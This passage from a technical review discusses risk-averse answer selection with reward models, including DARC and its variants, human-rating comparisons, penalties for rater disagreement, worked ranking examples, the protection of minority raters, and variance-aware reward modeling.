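The two penalties also respond differently to a change of scale. If a reward model's scores all double, so does their standard deviation, and the ranking by mean minus λ standard deviations stays the same. The variance quadruples, so β has to be halved to preserve the ranking. Zou and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every score does not change the entropic ranking. They present this as useful because reward models are often determined only up to a shift and a rescaling, but the property does not cover rescaling.

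DARC has two further versions, both based on the risk premium, μ̂ − V, or on the standard deviation:

- DARC-τ excludes candidates whose risk premium exceeds a limit τ. In the experiments, τ is the 25th percentile of the premiums for that prompt, so only about a quarter of the candidates remain.
- DARC-ε keeps every candidate whose entropic value is within ε of the best and chooses the one with the lowest standard deviation. The default ε is 0.25.

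### Combining several reward models

Few developers can collect several human ratings for every candidate. Zou and colleagues instead have a language model reword each candidate about eight times without changing its meaning, then score all the versions with a reward model. They use the standard deviation of these scores as a proxy for human disagreement.

A single reward model may be wrong in ways that rewording does not reveal, so DARC can also use M reward models. It first puts their scores on a common scale by subtracting each model's mean for the prompt and dividing by its standard deviation. Next it computes an entropic value V_m under each model, and combines these by

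−(1/γ)·log( (1/M)·Σ exp(−γV_m) ).

The combined value is again a worst case with a KL penalty, now over the weights given to the reward models. Suppose three models assign a candidate the values 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, which average 0.43. The combined value is 0.20 for γ = 1 and −0.39 for γ = 10, and it approaches the lowest value, −0.5, as γ grows. DARC uses the largest risk premium.

If γ equals β, the formula reduces to the entropic value of all the pooled scores. Setting them to different values lets a developer be more cautious about differences between reward models than about differences between wordings, or the reverse.

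With three reward models, DARC-ε's choice scored higher than the ordinary choice on 296 of 500 prompts, the same on 168 and lower on 36. These scores came from the same three models used in the selection, so they show that the rule finds answers on which the models agree, but people might not prefer those answers.

### What human raters thought

For stronger evidence, Zou and colleagues had five people rate each chosen answer from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had chosen it. The baselines are best-of-K selection, which picks the candidate with the highest average reward, and RBoN, which adds a small bonus for answers to which the language model assigns high probability. In the table, disagreement is the average standard deviation across raters, and CVaR is the mean score on the worst tenth of prompts.

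| Method | Mean, all | Disagreement, all | CVaR, all | Mean, high-disagreement | Disagreement, high-disagreement | CVaR, high-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| RBoN | 7.71 | 0.62 | 7.26 | 7.95 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 | 8.11 | 0.65 | 7.35 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

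DARC-ε did best or joint best on every measure, and its advantage grew as raters disagreed more about the best-of-K answer. On the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, it gained 0.13 points and tied on 80 of 100 prompts. On the fifth with the most disagreement, it gained 1.04 points, with 51 wins and 4 losses.

The rise in the mean is surprising for a method that penalises disagreement. If best-of-K had used the true average ratings, it would already have chosen the candidate with the highest average, and no penalty could have raised the mean further. The gain must therefore come from correcting errors in the scores used for selection. The paper's three worked examples fit this explanation, since DARC's answer also had the higher average human rating in each. In one, the reward model had given a higher score to an answer that misdescribed a song and then reproduced its lyrics.

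When the reward model used for selection also scored the results, the mean fell slightly, as expected. For Llama-3.1-8B on the MT-Bench prompts, it fell from 4.53 to 4.46. The mean human rating did not always rise either. With a language model trained by rDPO, which corrects for flipped preference labels, adding DARC-ε lowered the mean from 8.17 to 8.15 and disagreement from 0.69 to 0.58.

Several inconsistencies make the size of the effect uncertain. In another analysis of human ratings in the paper, DARC-ε's average gain is 0.13 points overall and 0.35 on high-disagreement prompts, compared with 0.52 and 0.72 in the table, and Zou and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also define the high-disagreement prompts in three ways. If they chose these prompts by the spread of ratings for the best-of-K answer, part of the fall from 1.00 to 0.65 is due to chance, because five ratings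 sometimes differ widely by luck. The comparison with RBoN's 0.81 is fairer. The paper also reports a "Tradeoff" score, the mean minus 1.99 times the disagreement, but two of its entries for these prompts are about 0.3 higher than the values calculated from the other columns, so the separate figures for the mean and the disagreement are more reliable.

CVaR here covers the worst prompts, not the least satisfied raters. The method averages the five ratings for each answer before applying CVaR, so an answer that one rater hates can still score well.

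The proxy for disagreement is informative but imprecise. Its rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.65, and 0.41 after controlling for length and average reward. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also in the proxy's top 100, compared with 20 expected by chance. But on a simple riddle about overtaking the second runner in a race, the five raters agreed completely while the proxy was 3.2, because formatting affected the reward model's scores. On a probability question whose answer broke off before the final number, the human standard deviation was 1.6 and the proxy was zero.

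Rewording that also removes padding and flattery helps with the first kind of error. On prompts chosen to expose such weaknesses, a mixture of both kinds of rewording raised the rank correlation from 0.46 to 0.57. The mixture's overall mean rating was 7.96, slightly lower than with plain rewording. Zou and colleagues report that using eight versions adds only about 2 per cent to the running time, but this figure appears to cover scoring the versions and not writing them.

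### More raters do not remove disagreement

The confidence bound and the worst case lead to the same formula for different reasons. Suppose the ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 2 in the whole population. The standard error of the mean is 0.89 with five raters and 0.09 with 500, so with 500 there is little doubt about the mean. But the standard deviation of the ratings is still about 2, because the population is as divided as before.

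A penalty for estimation error should therefore use a radius that shrinks as the number of raters grows, while a penalty for disagreement should use a fixed radius. For one answer chosen in advance, a 95 per cent lower limit subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which is 1.47 points with five raters and 0.15 with 500. A fixed radius of 0.125 subtracts one point with either number of raters. Adding the two penalties together would subtract about 2.5 points with five raters and 1.1 with 500.

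Zou and colleagues recognise the distinction in an appendix, but argue that the same form of penalty can serve both purposes. They are right, but the two purposes need different coefficients. If a developer derives λ from the confidence bound, the protection against disagreement disappears as ratings accumulate. If the developer instead tunes λ with five raters and keeps that value with 500, the rule still subtracts for estimation error that the additional raters have largely removed.

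The spread within an ensemble of reward models is mostly estimation error, and the spread across rewordings measures a reward model's sensitivity to style, so neither directly measures how much people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives model uncertainty and annotator disagreement separate weights, but tests the method only with simulated annotators on small grid worlds and simulated robots.

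### An answer that nobody rates lower

Suppose everyone gives answer A a 5, while half the raters give answer B a 5 and the other half give it a 9. B has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. With λ = 1.5, mean-minus-deviation scoring gives B a value of 7 − 3 = 4 and A a value of 5, so it ranks A first even though nobody rated B below A.

Using the exact worst case avoids this mistake. A λ of 1.5 corresponds to a radius of 1.125, and the formula is exact only if no rating is more than two thirds of a standard deviation above the mean, but the 9s are a full standard deviation above it. The formula's value of 4 requires a total weight of 1.25 on the 5s and −0.25 on the 9s. With non-negative weights, the mean is lowest when all the weight is on the 5s. B's worst-case mean is then 5, and the two answers tie.

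For λ below 1, the formula is exact in this example and B ranks first. A larger λ makes the formula more likely to lower an answer's score because raters liked it. This can already happen at λ = 1.46, the value from the confidence bound with five raters.

The entropic value ranks B first at any β, because raising a rating always raises the entropic value. At β = 1, it is 5.67 for B and 5 for A. The variance approximation can fall when a rating rises. It gives both answers 5 at β = 1 and ranks A first for any larger β.

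The other two versions of DARC lose the property too. B's risk premium is 1.33, so DARC-τ with a limit of 1 would exclude it and choose A. For DARC-ε, suppose that 85 per cent of raters give B a 5 and 15 per cent give it a 9. B's entropic value is then 5.16, which is within 0.25 of A's, so DARC-ε chooses A, whose ratings do not vary. DARC-ε had the best human ratings, so this flaw may rarely matter in practice. First discarding every candidate that some other candidate matches or beats with every rater would avoid it.

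### Minorities and bland answers

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that averages hide the difference between an answer that divides people and one that most people find acceptable. A penalty for disagreement favours the answer that most people find acceptable, but whether this protects a minority depends on what the minority thinks of the alternatives.

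Consider three answers. The first gets 7 from 80 per cent of people and 2 from the rest. The second gets 5 from 80 per cent and 10 from the rest. The third gets 5.5 from everyone.

| Answer | Mean | Mean − ½ standard deviation | Entropic value, β = 1 | Lower group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked by a fifth | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.58 | 2.0 |
| Loved by a fifth | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.22 | 5.0 |
| Bland | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 5.5 |

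All three cautious rules choose the bland answer. Choosing it over the first answer raises the minority's rating from 2 to 5.5 and lowers the majority's by 1.5 points. Choosing it over the second lowers the minority's rating by 4.5 points and raises the majority's by only half a point. The standard deviation penalises the first two answers equally, because it treats unusually high ratings the same way as unusually low ones. The entropic value and the lower group average distinguish between them, so they are better suited to protecting a minority from bad answers, although they still do not reward an answer for pleasing a minority.

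These rules also judge each prompt separately. If a fifth of the raters dislike each answer, the rules give the same result whether those raters are the same people every time or different ones. MaxMin-RLHF distinguishes these cases because it averages over prompts within each group, but the groups must be known or estimated.

Estimating disagreement from preference data is a further difficulty. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, consider a reward model that predicts a mean r and a standard deviation s for each answer and treats the reward as normally distributed. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

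Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, this is 76 per cent. It is also 76 per cent if the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 1.9. A single pair therefore cannot show which of its two answers is the controversial one, however many people vote on it.

Fang and colleagues prove that even complete preference data cannot determine the scale of the means and standard deviations, since multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no preference. This rescaling does not affect a ranking by mean minus λ standard deviations, but it can change a ranking by the entropic value.

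Their remedy is to ask people whether each answer exceeds two fixed levels of quality. The shares who place an answer above each level are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of its ratings. Suppose the levels are 4 and 7. If 98 per cent of people put an answer above 4 and 16 per cent put it above 7, its mean is about 6 and its standard deviation about 1. If the shares are 69 and 31 per cent, the mean is about 5.5 and the standard deviation about 3.

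In the experiments, however, these labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge, not from a group of people. They raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 73.2 to 82.1 per cent for a model trained on one dataset of split votes. Part of that gain may come from the extra information supplied by a strong external model, which the baselines did not have.

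Fang and colleagues then chose among several answers to each of 500 prompts by a quantile of the predicted reward, such as the 10 per cent quantile, which is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. Lower quantiles led to answers that a larger reward model scored higher on average. This result, like DARC's higher mean human rating, suggests that the penalty corrects errors in the reward model. It provides no evidence about minorities, because the larger model gave each answer a single score.

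Horwitz and colleagues use the probability that one answer beats another instead of a reward. Earlier methods train a language model to have a high average win rate against an opponent's answers, but Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure such as CVaR. Suppose one answer has a 50 per cent chance of beating each alternative, while another has a 90 per cent chance against half of them and a 10 per cent chance against the rest. Both win 50 per cent of the time on average, but the second wins only 10 per cent of the time against its worst half of the alternatives. They report that risk-sensitive training improved safety without a statistically significant fall in the overall win rate.

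The version analysed in most detail takes the worst case over the opponent's answers, not over people. Each win probability is already an average over raters, so an answer that half the population loves and half hates can have the same win probability as one that everybody is indifferent to. The general formula also allows a worst case over groups of annotators, which would distinguish the two answers, but only if the data record which group each judgement came from.
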